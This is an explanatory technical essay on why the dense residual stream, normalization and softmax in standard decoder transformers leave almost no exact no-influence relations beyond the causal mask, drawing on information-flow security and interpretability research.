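# The dense residual stream as an obstacle to static no-influence claims in standard transformers

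## What a no-influence claim is and how a transformer is wired

A no-influence claim is the statement that no change to a given input of a system can change a given output. For example, a company that serves a language model to many people at once might want to claim that nothing one customer types can alter another customer's answer. Testing can refute such a claim with a single counterexample but can hardly establish it, because there are too many inputs to try. A prompt of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take 50,000^1,000 forms. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for AI safety in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. They write that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability, but verifying that it lacks one requires analysing its internals.

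Static analysis is another way to support a no-influence claim. The analyst reasons from the model's wiring, and sometimes from its fixed weights (the numbers set in training), without running the model on any data. If the wiring has no path from the input to the output, the claim holds for every input value. Whether this method works depends on the architecture, and it is difficult to apply to the transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and every layer reads from this vector and adds its output back to it. The wiring of a standard transformer therefore rules out almost no influence except that of later tokens on earlier ones.

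### Definition

Take a function f with two inputs, a and b. The input b has no influence on the output if

f(a, b) = f(a, b′) for every a and for every pair of values b and b′.

An equivalent condition is that there is a function g such that f(a, b) = g(a) for all a and b. This function is g(a) = f(a, b0), where b0 is any fixed value of b. Mathematicians then say that f factors through a.

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) gives the factoring version of the definition for models in general, including those whose output is a probability distribution. When a model has several outputs, one discards all but one and checks whether the remaining output can be computed without b. For example, if f(a, b) = (a + 1, a·b), then b influences the second output but not the first, so a no-influence claim has to specify which output it is about.

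The words "for every a" mean that a single exception makes a no-influence claim false. Suppose f returns a, except when a equals 7, in which case it returns b. Then b influences the output, although a million random tests that miss 7 would not detect it. Any effect counts, however small, so an input that can shift the output by a billionth has influence in this sense.

Computer security calls the same idea non-interference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models*, which models a system as a machine that takes commands from users and shows each user some output. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all of the first group's commands from any sequence of commands leaves what the second group sees unchanged. Later work usually varies the input instead of deleting it. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and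 Myers, 2003) says that varying the confidential input must not change the public output. The usual proof compares two runs that differ only in the confidential input. This is the definition above, with a as the public input, b as the confidential input and f(a, b) as the public output.

*A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) proves that one user's inputs interfere with another user's outputs if and only if they can have a causal effect on those outputs while the other inputs stay fixed. The paper studies websites from the outside, with no model of the program and little control over it, and also proves that sound detection of information flows is impossible under those conditions. Someone with a transformer's code and weights is much better placed to detect them.

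A no-influence claim about the numbers a model returns does not rule out influence on other things, such as how long the model takes to run or how much power it draws. In security, Sabelfeld and Myers list both among the ways a program can reveal a secret without putting it in its output.

### The path rule

Drawing the model as a diagram is a way to apply the definition without trying inputs. Each variable is a wire, and each operation is a box with input and output wires. A directed path is a chain of connected wires and boxes followed in the direction of computation. Tull and colleagues give the rule that underlies most static no-influence claims: if no directed path runs from an input X to an output Y, then X cannot influence Y.

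The proof is short enough to do on a small case. Let a model compute

u = f(x1, x2)
v = g(x2, x3)
y1 = h(u)
y2 = k(u, v)

and ask whether x3 can influence y1. Only y1 is of interest, so discard y2. The box k now has no purpose and can go. Nothing else uses v, so v and the box g can go too, and with g goes the only box that took x3. What remains is y1 = h(f(x1, x2)), which is a function of x1 and x2 alone. The model has factored in just the way the definition requires.

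The argument holds for any functions f, g, h and k, so for a neural network it holds before, during and after training. But it assumes that the diagram is complete. If g and h shared memory that the diagram didn't show, the diagram and the conclusion would both be wrong.

An input with no path to an output cannot influence it, but an input with a path may also have no influence. For example, in y = x1 + 0·x2, x2 has a path to y through a multiplication and a sum, but no influence on it. An analyst who can inspect the weights as well as the wiring can find this zero and delete the connection, but only because the weight is exactly zero. A weight of 0.000001 would leave a small influence. Looking for zeros also misses some cases. In y = (x1 + x2) − x2, no weight is zero, yet x2 has no influence in exact arithmetic because its two contributions cancel.

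A path can also carry no influence when the steps into and out of a vector use different coordinates, and this case will matter a good deal for transformers. Suppose that u is a vector with two coordinates, that x writes only to the first, and that y reads only the second. Then x influences u and u influences y, but x does not influence y. If the diagram shows u as a single wire, it contains a path from x to y, so we can't use the rule to show that x does not influence y. If the diagram shows each coordinate as a separate wire, there is no such path. A more detailed diagram can remove paths in this way only if the model has an internal division for it to follow.

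Static checks on ordinary programs have the same limitation. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, described a compiler that certifies a program only if no statement in it specifies a forbidden flow of information. Their own example of a safe program that fails the check is

if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z

where the policy forbids a flow from z to y. The assignment can never run, since x cannot both equal 0 and differ from 0, but it is there in the text and the compiler rejects the program. An exact check is out of reach for programs in general, because it would also have to decide whether an arbitrary computation ever halts. A transformer with a fixed maximum input length always halts, so that obstacle falls away, and what stands in its place is the sheer number of inputs. Goguen and Meseguer complained of the practical result: analyses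 that chain together everything that might flow end up with many cases that cannot occur and that somebody still has to examine.

A static analysis of wiring therefore has two possible results, "no influence" and "don't know". An architecture is more useful for this purpose if the analysis returns "no influence" more often.

### A text model whose wiring follows the sentence

Tull and colleagues give an example in which the rule yields something useful. It uses DisCoCirc, a family of language models in which each person or thing mentioned in a text has its own wire. Words are boxes on those wires. An intransitive verb such as "laughs" changes one wire, and a transitive verb such as "likes" takes in the wires of its subject and object and changes both. All other wires are unchanged. A parser works out the text's grammar and arranges the boxes to match.

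The sentence is "Alice hired Bob and then spoke to Claire". Write A0, B0 and C0 for the initial states of the three people. The model then computes

(A1, B1) = hired(A0, B0)
(A2, C1) = spoke-to(A1, C0)

and Bob's final state is B1. The only box that feeds B1 is "hired", and its inputs are A0 and B0. No directed path leads from C0 to B1, so Bob's final state cannot depend on Claire's initial state, whatever functions the model has learned for the two verbs. The converse fails. Bob's initial state affects A1, and A1 enters the box that produces C1, so news of Bob can reach Claire by way of Alice.

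The order of events matters. For "Alice spoke to Claire and then hired Bob", the same construction gives a path from Claire through Alice to Bob, so it no longer supports the claim that Claire has no influence on Bob.

Tull and colleagues then ask the model whether Bob is employed. Since Claire's wire cannot affect the answer, someone who wants to know why the model answered "yes" can ignore that half of the circuit. They can replace "hired" with "fired" in the rest and check that the answer changes. This is an illustration on paper, not a result about a trained system, but it shows how a no-influence claim can shrink the part of a model that one has to understand.

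Tull and colleagues point out that the behaviour in this example suits a list of facts in chronological order but may be unwelcome elsewhere. Readers often revise an earlier belief in light of a later sentence, and this wiring prevents that for Bob. The claim is also limited because the parser determines the wiring from the text, so it covers changes to Claire's initial state but not changes to the words. Replacing "Claire" with "Bob" in the sentence gives the model a different diagram, to which the old claim does not apply.

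In a fully connected layer of an ordinary neural network, every neuron takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs, so a single layer gives every input a path to every output. Tull and colleagues conclude that a trained deep network will typically have no exact no-influence relations, and at most approximate ones. They think this is why so much work on explaining such networks measures how strongly each input affects the output, since the answer to whether it has any effect is usually yes.

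### The wiring of a transformer

A transformer is not fully connected in quite this sense, and its exact wiring determines what one can claim about it. The description below covers decoder transformers, which generate text by predicting one token at a time.

The model first cuts the text into tokens and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. We write x_0 for the list of these vectors, one per position. Each vector may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The model then passes the list through its layers in turn, each consisting of several attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block). Here, a component is a single attention head or a single MLP. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these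 scores to predict the next token.

An attention head moves information between positions. From the vector x_i at each position i it computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with learned matrices:

query q_i = W_Q x_i, key k_i = W_K x_i, value v_i = W_V x_i.

To work out what position i receives from position j, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at j and divides it by a constant, which gives a score s_ij. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1:

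A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (sum of exp(s_im) over all permitted positions m).

For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The head then averages the values using these weights and multiplies the result by another matrix, W_O, to get its output at position i.

The word "permitted" refers to the causal mask, the rule that a position may attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The attention weight on any later position is exactly zero, whatever the text. Without this rule, a model in training could use the token it is supposed to predict.

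An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix W_1, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix W_2. Attention is therefore the only way one position can affect another.

What ties the components together is addition. In the notation that Barez and colleagues use, slightly adapted, layer l does the following:

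x′_l = x_(l−1) + Attn_l(x_(l−1))
x_l = x′_l + MLP_l(x′_l)

or, in short, x_l = x_(l−1) + attention + MLP. Here Attn_l is the sum of the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and the MLP takes its input after the heads have added theirs. Applying the equation repeatedly gives

x_l = x_0 + (the outputs of all attention heads and MLPs up to layer l).

The vector at a position is a running total. It starts as the token's embedding, and each component adds its output to it.

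This running total is called the residual stream, and the usual terms for describing it come from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* describes each layer as "reading" from the stream by one linear map and "writing" to it by another, and the stream as a communication channel that does no processing. In these terms, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_1 are read matrices, while W_O and W_2 are write matrices. A component's output stays in the stream unless a later component removes it by writing its negative. The paper also observes that the stream's coordinates have no special status, since rotating the whole space and adjusting every read and write matrix to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

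That observation matters for the path rule. The stream at a given position is one vector with no built-in compartments, and Tull and colleagues draw it as a single wire in their diagram of a transformer. Every component at that position writes to the wire, and every later component reads from it. In the example with two coordinates, splitting a wire removed the empty path, but nothing in the transformer's architecture marks where to split this one.

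Descriptions of this kind tend to leave out normalization. Most transformers rescale the vector before a component reads it, typically by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Elhage and colleagues set this step aside because one can merge it into the neighbouring weights, up to a variable scaling factor. Barez and colleagues do the same, noting that the approximation is for a fixed input. That seems reasonable for explaining a single computation, but a no-influence claim is about what happens when the input changes, and the scaling factor then changes too. The model computes this factor from all the entries of the vector, so a change to any one entry can alter what a component reads from all the others.

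### Explicit and implicit flow

Attention has one more feature that can mislead anyone who traces influence by following values. Denning and Denning described the general problem with a program of two lines, in which x is either 0 or 1:

y := 1
if x = 0 then y := 0

When the program ends, y equals x, even though the program only assigns the constants 1 and 0 to y. Denning and Denning called this an implicit flow, meaning that x determines whether some other value is assigned to y. In an explicit flow, such as y := x, the value itself passes from one variable to the other.

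Implicit flows are easy to miss by watching a program run. If x is 1, the assignment in the second line never happens, so a monitor that tracks assignments detects no flow, but an observer can still tell from y = 1 that x was 1. Sabelfeld and Myers give this as the reason static checking can be more accurate. Confidentiality is a property of all possible runs, and a compiler can examine the branch that a particular run skips.

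An attention head has both explicit and implicit flow. The values carry content from one position to another, which is explicit flow. The queries and keys determine how much of each value gets through, which is implicit flow. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head moves information from is separate from what information it moves.

The implicit part is enough for influence, as a small example shows. Suppose position 3 attends to positions 1 and 2, ignoring its attention to itself. The value at position 1 is 0 whatever token stands there, and the value at position 2 is 10. If both attention scores are 0, each weight is one half and the head's average is 5. If a different token at position 1 raises that position's score to 2, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12, and the average falls to about 1.2. The value at position 1 is 0 in both cases, but changing the token there still changes the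 result because it takes weight away from position 2.

The definition of no influence applies to both of these routes, since it depends only on whether f(a, b) changes with b. The path rule also covers both, as long as the diagram includes the wires from the keys and queries through the softmax to the output. An analyst who concluded that an input has no influence only because a head's value matrices carry nothing from it would be making the same mistake as the monitor.

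## What the wiring of a standard decoder rules out

Applying the path rule to a decoder transformer requires drawing the query, key and value wires as well as the additions to the residual stream. A model with two layers and three tokens is enough to work out the answer, and the same argument covers any number of layers and tokens.

### Three tokens and two layers

Call the tokens t1, t2 and t3, and write x_(l,i) for the residual stream at position i after layer l. The embedding step turns the three tokens into x_(0,1), x_(0,2) and x_(0,3). The first layer then computes

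x_(1,1) from x_(0,1)
x_(1,2) from x_(0,1) and x_(0,2)
x_(1,3) from x_(0,1), x_(0,2) and x_(0,3)

and the second layer does the same one level up. The final matrix turns x_(2,1), x_(2,2) and x_(2,3) into the outputs y1, y2 and y3.

At position 2, for example, each head in the first layer forms its query from x_(0,2) and its keys and values from x_(0,1) and x_(0,2). The MLP and the skip connection use only vectors at position 2. The skip connection adds a layer's output to the vector the layer received instead of replacing that vector.

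The arrows from t3 lead only to x_(0,3), x_(1,3), x_(2,3) and y3. The arrows from t2 lead to positions 2 and 3, and those from t1 lead to every position.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | path | path | path |
| t2 | no path | path | path |
| t3 | no path | no path | path |

To extend this to any depth, suppose that after some layer the stream at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The next layer computes its vector at position i from the streams at positions 1 to i, so that vector also depends only on tokens 1 to i. The embeddings have this property, so every later layer does too, whatever the weights. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the mask as putting minus infinity in place of the forbidden scores. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so the attention weights on later positions are exactly 0.

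This is a useful guarantee. A company that puts the same long instructions before every customer's question can compute the vectors for those instructions once and reuse them, because nothing in the question can change them. (Whether customers whose prompts share a batch can affect each other is a separate matter, since the diagram covers one sequence only.)

With 1,000 tokens, 499,500 of the 1,000,000 input-output pairs have no path, which is almost half, but these pairs are spread very unevenly. None of the 999 later tokens has a path to the first output, while every token has a path to the last output, which predicts the next word. The causal mask therefore doesn't rule out any part of the prompt as an influence on the model's answer.

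Information can also take many routes. In the small model, t1 can reach y3 by moving directly to position 3 in either the first or second layer, or by stopping at position 2 on the way. With 1,000 tokens and 32 layers, there are about 10^59 routes from the first position to the last, if each route has one position per layer. A no-influence claim would require all of them to be blocked.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also treat attention masks as directed graphs in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. They prove that in a simplified attention-only network with bounded weights, each position's context converges on the first token as the number of layers grows, while any other token's share shrinks exponentially. That share stays above zero at any finite depth because softmax gives every visible position a positive weight. A model can therefore nearly ignore a token, but this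 doesn't justify claiming that the token has exactly zero influence.

### Counting the connections in GPT-2 small

The diagram above treats each layer as one box. Drawing heads and MLPs separately might reveal some missing connections, which we can check in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 156 components. Researchers often search it for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that account for the model's behaviour on a task, and they need a list of its connections to start. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections and notes that every component is connected to all the components downstream of it.

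The reason is the running total. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write it out in a form that makes the connections explicit:

y_i = f_i(y_0 + y_1 + ... + y_(i−1)),

where y_0 is the embedding and y_i is the output of the i-th layer, counting attention and MLP layers separately. Each earlier output is a term in the sum that f_i receives, so each has a direct connection to f_i, however many layers lie between.

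The total for GPT-2 small follows from counting sources. A head in layer l can receive the embedding and the outputs of the 13 components in each of the l − 1 layers before it, which makes 1 + 13(l − 1) sources. Added up over the 12 layers, that is 12 + 13 × 66 = 870. Then:

- Heads: 12 per layer, each with separate query, key and value inputs, give 12 × 3 × 870 = 31,320 connections.
- MLPs: one per layer, each also receiving from the 12 heads in its own layer, give 870 + 144 = 1,014.
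- The final output receives from the embedding and all 156 components, which gives 157.

The sum is 32,491. The same arithmetic for 40 layers of 40 heads gives 3,877,661, which matches the 3.88 million connections that Bhaskar and colleagues report for the code-writing model CodeLlama-13B.

If a head's three inputs are counted as one, GPT-2 small has 11,611 connected pairs out of the 12,403 possible among its 156 components, the embedding and the output. The other 792 are pairs of heads in the same layer, which run in parallel, so every pair at different depths is connected. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes newer models in the same terms. Of these, Qwen3 4B has the most components, with 1,188.

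Small design changes remove very few of these connections. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that some models, such as Google's PaLM, run the attention heads and the MLP of a layer in parallel, so the MLP takes its input before the heads add their output. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, this would remove 144 connections and leave 32,347.

Separating the positions only multiplies the number of connections. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) draws each head once per position and connects it to the keys and values at its own and earlier positions. For a ten-token prompt, GPT-2 small has 324,910 connections within positions. Attention adds 15,840 more, with one key and one value connection for each of the 55 permitted pairs of positions in each of the 144 heads.

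Only a few of these connections may matter for a given task. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. Working backwards from the output, their algorithm replaces what each connection carries with the value from a different prompt, and deletes the connection if the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold. It kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Because the threshold was above zero, the deleted connections may still carry something on this kind of sentence, and they may carry a great deal on other text.

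Cutting a single connection in the model as built is also hard, because each component receives the sum of all earlier outputs and cannot leave one of them out. To delete connections one at a time, Bhaskar and colleagues had to replace the residual stream with a list that keeps every earlier output separate, which takes considerably more memory.

### What normalization and softmax add

So far, we have treated the residual stream as a single wire. Elhage and colleagues point out that each head reads and writes only a small part of it, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, so heads can easily write to disjoint subspaces and not interact. If they did, we could split the wire and remove the connections between heads that use different subspaces. In a real transformer, two further steps prevent this, even if the subspaces are perfectly separate.

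Normalization is one way a component can influence another without writing to the coordinates it reads. In many models, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, component A writes only to the first, and component B reads only the second after normalization. If the stream is (1, 1), the root mean square is 1 and B reads 1. If A changes the first coordinate to 7, the root mean square becomes √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, and B reads 0.2.

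The effect is usually smaller in a large model. If A adds a vector at right angles to the rest of the stream and a tenth as long, the stream's length grows by a factor of √1.01, and the part B reads becomes about 0.5% smaller. This still counts as influence under the definition used here, unless the part B reads is exactly zero.

On the diagram, each normalization connects every input coordinate to every output coordinate. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates in its residual stream and 25 normalizations, two in each layer and one before the output. Even if an analyst split the stream into 768 wires, the first normalization would join them all again.

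GPT-2's normalization also subtracts the mean of the entries. This causes less trouble because it is a fixed linear transformation that one can fold into the read matrices, as Elhage and colleagues explain. An analyst could then look for the resulting connections in the weights. The division causes more trouble because its size depends on the input. It makes each path's weight depend on everything in the stream, so the paths are no longer separate.

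A weaker claim can still hold at the last normalization. If the only effect of A's write is to change the scale there, and the model adds no constant terms afterwards, every token's score is multiplied by the same positive number, which changes the probabilities but not the ranking of the tokens. This does not hold earlier in the model. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* considers adding a vector to the stream partway through. The contributions of all later layers then change nonlinearly, mainly because of the MLPs and the normalization, and the note concludes that the additive form of the stream gives no guarantees about the result.

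Normalization could be designed so that it does not couple coordinates when the model is in use. Batch normalization, which is common in image models, does this by estimating a mean and variance during training and holding them fixed afterwards. Elhage and colleagues suggest that it might be worth training transformers this way. Another option is to leave normalization out, as *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* does for a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Each path in that model is then a fixed product of matrices. Results from such a small model are weak evidence about whether a large one would train well without normalization.

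Softmax is the other step, and it couples positions instead of coordinates, because all the attention weights at a position share one denominator. Raising the score of position m lowers the weight on every other visible position j at the rate

∂A_ij/∂s_im = −A_ij A_im.

Both weights on the right are positive, so this is never zero. With 1,000 visible positions and equal weights it is −0.000001, which is tiny but enough to defeat an exact claim. The effect on the head's average r_i is

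∂r_i/∂s_im = A_im (v_m − r_i),

where v_m is the value at position m. In the earlier example, position 1 had a value of 0, the average was 5 and the weight was one half, so raising that position's score lowered the average at an initial rate of 2.5. The effect vanishes only when the value at position m equals the average.

Keeping keys and values in separate parts of the stream therefore does not keep them from interacting. A component that writes only to the part used for keys changes how much of each value the head passes on, and so changes what the head writes to the part used for values. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an attention pattern technically depends on all source tokens up to the current position, though their analysis mostly considers two tokens at a time.

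Neither step weakens the causal mask. Normalization works on one position at a time, and the softmax denominator includes only visible positions.

Softmax can produce exact zeros on a computer, since in 32-bit arithmetic a score more than about 104 below the highest one gets a weight that rounds to zero. Replacing softmax with ReLU, which returns zero for all negative inputs, can also produce exact zeros, and Wu and colleagues note that ReLU can disconnect positions where softmax cannot. In both cases, the zero depends on the text. A static claim would need a proof that the score stays low enough for every possible prompt, and the wiring alone is not enough to prove this.

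### Order in depth

The diagram contains no arrow from a layer to an earlier one, so within one forward pass (one run of the input through all the layers), a component in layer 20 cannot influence anything in layer 5, at any position. An experimenter who alters a head in layer 20 knows without testing that the outputs of the first 19 layers will not change.

Similarly, no step after the last layer's heads moves information between positions, so what that layer writes at position 1 can affect only y1. The model can predict the next word without what the last layer writes at positions before the final one, but it still needs the keys and values that the layer's heads take from those positions.

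The claim about depth holds for a single forward pass, but a model makes many passes when it writes text. It chooses a token from its output, appends it to the prompt and repeats the forward pass, as Liang and colleagues describe. Layer 20 can thus influence layer 5 of the next pass by affecting which token the model chooses. People can read each token, and it carries little information, at most about 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000. But 1,000 generated tokens can carry up to about 15,600 bits from late layers to early ones, so the wiring doesn't rule out late layers influencing early ones over a whole answer.

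Most systems save the keys and values from earlier passes to avoid computing them again. This gives late layers no additional way to influence earlier ones, because each layer's saved keys and values go only to that layer's heads. If a model fed its last vector, rather than a token, into the next pass, its late layers would have a much wider channel to its early ones that people could not read as text.

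### Sliding-window attention

Some models use sliding-window attention, in which each position attends only to itself and the w − 1 positions before it, where w is the window size. Liang and colleagues list this among the common variants of attention. It adds exact zeros to the mask, so it should rule out more influence between positions.

Sliding-window attention rules out some influence between tokens, but less than the window size suggests. With a window of w positions, each layer can carry information forward by up to w − 1 positions, so a model with L layers has a reach of L(w − 1). In a model with two layers and a window of 3, for example, the output at position 10 depends on the first layer's results at positions 8, 9 and 10, and the result at position 8 depends on tokens 6, 7 and 8. The output can therefore depend on tokens 6 to 10, a reach of four positions, but tokens 1 to 5 have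 no path to it. A theorem of Wu and colleagues on how fast a windowed network's context converges on the first token relies on the same relationship. Its bound uses (N − 1)/(w − 1), rounded up, which is the number of layers needed to cross N positions.

With 32 layers and a window of 4,096, information can travel up to 32 × 4,095 = 131,040 positions. In a prompt of 32,768 tokens, the first token has a path to the last position after nine layers. The window rules out influence on the last position only when the prompt is longer than 131,041 tokens, and only from tokens more than 131,040 positions before it.

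*Two Heads Are Better than One* (2025) describes a variant called StreamingLLM, which keeps the first few tokens, usually about three to five, visible to every position. These tokens, called attention sinks, can influence every output, but they can't relay information from later tokens because the causal mask prevents them from attending to anything after themselves. If the two-layer model with a window of 3 has one sink, the output at position 10 can depend on token 1 and tokens 6 to 10, but tokens 2 to 5 still have no path to it.

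Mixing sliding-window layers with full-attention layers, as Google's Gemma 2 models do by alternating them, gives up the benefit entirely. A single full-attention layer restores a path from each token to every later position, however many sliding-window layers surround it. The token's information stays at its own position until it reaches the full-attention layer, moves to the later position in that layer, and remains there until the output.

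Even where a window rules out a distant token's influence on an output, the claim holds only if all the tokens in between are fixed. If the model generated some of those tokens, the distant token may have affected them, and they can be close enough to influence the output.

### Density, sharing and skip connections

Static no-influence claims are also hard to make about a plain stack of fully connected layers, an older design with no skip connections or residual stream. This difficulty follows from what Tull and colleagues observed about such layers. It therefore helps to separate three properties of the transformer: its matrices are dense, its components share one vector, and its layers have skip connections.

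Density is the main obstacle to static no-influence claims. A dense matrix has no entries fixed at zero, so each input coordinate can affect every output coordinate. Components can share a vector without influencing each other if the wiring restricts which coordinates each one reads and writes. For example, suppose two components with skip connections share a vector with four coordinates. Component A reads only coordinate 1 and writes only coordinate 2, while component B reads only coordinate 3 and writes only coordinate 4. Without normalization, neither can influence the other.

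How far influence can spread through dense layers depends on which parts of the model share a stream. If a model has two separate streams, each with its own dense layers and output, no input to the first stream can influence the output of the second. Within each stream, every input can still influence every part of the output. A standard transformer has only one stream per position, so no such separation limits the spread.

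Sharing a narrow vector also creates unwanted connections. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* multiplies the write and read matrices of its small transformer to get the direct weight between each pair of endpoints. Its inputs, 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, all pass through a 256-dimensional stream, which can hold only 256 mutually orthogonal directions. Many pairs must therefore have non-zero weights whether or not they are related. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The paper attributes such weights to compressing many connections into one small stream.

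Skip connections create no new input-output pairs in a dense model. A skip connection adds each coordinate to itself, so it cannot link coordinate 1 to coordinate 2. The networks that Wu and colleagues analyse have no skip connections, yet every earlier token still reaches every later position.

Skip connections add direct routes between components. Without them, each component in GPT-2 small would read only what the step before it produced. The heads would have 12 × 36 = 432 connections, the MLPs 144 and the output 1, for a total of 577 instead of 32,491. The same 11,611 pairs of components would still have a path between them, because information could pass from step to step. Conmy and colleagues make the related point that the connections between non-adjacent layers come from the additivity of the residual stream, and that drawing them determines which effects count as direct and which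 as indirect.

In the version without skip connections, all information passes through every layer, so replacing the MLPs of layer 7 with a constant would cut off everything before them from everything after. In the real GPT-2 small, 14,694 connections run from the embedding and the first six layers straight past layer 7 to later layers and the output. Removing all of layer 7 would leave these connections in place. A check or filter inside a single component therefore cannot support a no-influence claim about the whole model.

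The wiring determines which influences can occur, but not how strong they are. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured how small changes to the stream spread through three language models on 1,000 text samples. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, only about seven directions of change survived from the first layer to the last, by a measure that gives little weight to faint ones. In OLMo 3 7B, the number fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterward, although the wiring was identical. Training had made the model insensitive to most changes, but that does not mean their effects were exactly zero.

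## Whether trained weights remove influences that the wiring allows

Training could in principle remove many of the influences that the wiring allows, by setting weights to exactly zero or making contributions cancel. A theorem from 2025 implies that ordinary training almost never does this exactly.

### Zero everywhere or almost nowhere

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, a decoder transformer gives every prompt a different last-token vector, so the map from prompts to vectors is injective. This vector is the residual stream at the last position after the last layer, and the model predicts the next token from it. The theorem covers transformers with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, trained from random weights by any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between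 0 and 1.

The proof uses the fact that, for a fixed prompt, the last-token state is a real-analytic function of the weights. A function is real-analytic if it equals a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are their sums, products and compositions, and their quotients where the denominator is never zero. A transformer consists of such functions: matrix products, softmax, normalization (with a small constant that prevents division by zero) and a smooth activation function in the MLPs.

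A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, in the model y = w1·w2·x, changing the input from x = 1 to x = 2 changes the output by w1·w2, which is zero only if w1 = 0 or w2 = 0. Those are two lines in the plane of possible weights, and a random point in the plane has probability zero of landing on either.

For two prompts s and s′, let θ stand for all the weights and r for the last-token state, and define

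h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

If h is non-zero for one θ, it is non-zero for almost every θ. Nikolaou and colleagues construct a θ where h is non-zero for every pair of prompts. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, they switch off every head and MLP, so that the last token's state is its embedding plus a position vector, and choose these vectors so that the two states differ. If the prompts differ only earlier, as "cat sat" and "dog sat" do, they switch on one head that attends to the first position where the prompts differ. For example, if the head's value is 1 for "cat" and 0 for the other words, and the last position gives 0.9 of its attention to the first, the head returns 0.9 for "cat sat" and 0 for "dog sat".

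Finitely many prompts form finitely many pairs, and a finite union of sets with zero volume also has zero volume. Almost every weight setting therefore separates all the prompts at once.

Trained weights are not random, however, and training might move them to the exceptional settings. A gradient step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. This could cause a problem if a step collapsed a whole region of weights onto a set of zero volume. With the loss θ²/2, for instance, a step size of 1 sends every θ to 0, while a step size of 0.5 only halves it. For a transformer, the factor by which a step scales volume is a real-analytic function of the weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that it is non-zero when all the weights are zero. It is therefore non-zero almost everywhere, so the step has probability zero of moving random starting weights onto the exceptional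 set. The same reasoning applies to every later step and any choice of training batches.

### What this means for no-influence claims

By the theorem, every replacement of the fifth token changes the last-token state. The claim that the fifth token has no influence on that state is therefore false, since it requires every replacement to leave the state unchanged.

The argument applies not only to the last-token state but to any number that the model computes without rounding, at any layer and position. For two prompts that differ in one token, the difference between the number's two values is a real-analytic function of the weights. If this difference is zero for all weights and every such pair, the token has no influence by design. If it is non-zero for even one pair at one weight setting, the token has influence at almost every weight setting. For ordinary training to remove exactly an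 influence that the design permits, it would have to produce weights in the measure-zero set of exceptions.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, states a version of this for each layer separately. Either the layer fails to separate all prompts under every weight setting, or it separates them all under almost every one.

Standard transformers rule out some influences by design, mainly through the causal mask. A few of these influences are absent even though a path exists. For example, heads in GPT-2 add a constant vector, called a bias, to every key. For any given query, this adds the same amount to every attention score, and softmax cancels it. The key bias therefore has a path to the output but doesn't influence it, whatever the weights.

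Repeated words also produce an exact tie. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the first attention layer cannot by itself distinguish one token from a run of identical copies, because averaging identical values returns the same value however the head spreads its attention. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found the corresponding collapse in models that use RoPE or ALiBi, which encode position by adjusting attention scores instead of adding a position vector to the stream. If such a model has no special start token, "cat" and "cat cat" have the same last-token state whatever its weights. The model in the injectivity proof avoids this tie because it adds a learned vector for each position. The tie doesn't support a no-influence claim, since changing the first "cat" to "dog" still changes the state.

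### Collision tests

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched six language models for collisions, meaning pairs of prompts with the same last-token state. They drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, a mixed text collection and Python code, which gave about 5 billion pairs, and counted two states as colliding if the distance between them was below 10^-6. They found no collisions at any layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

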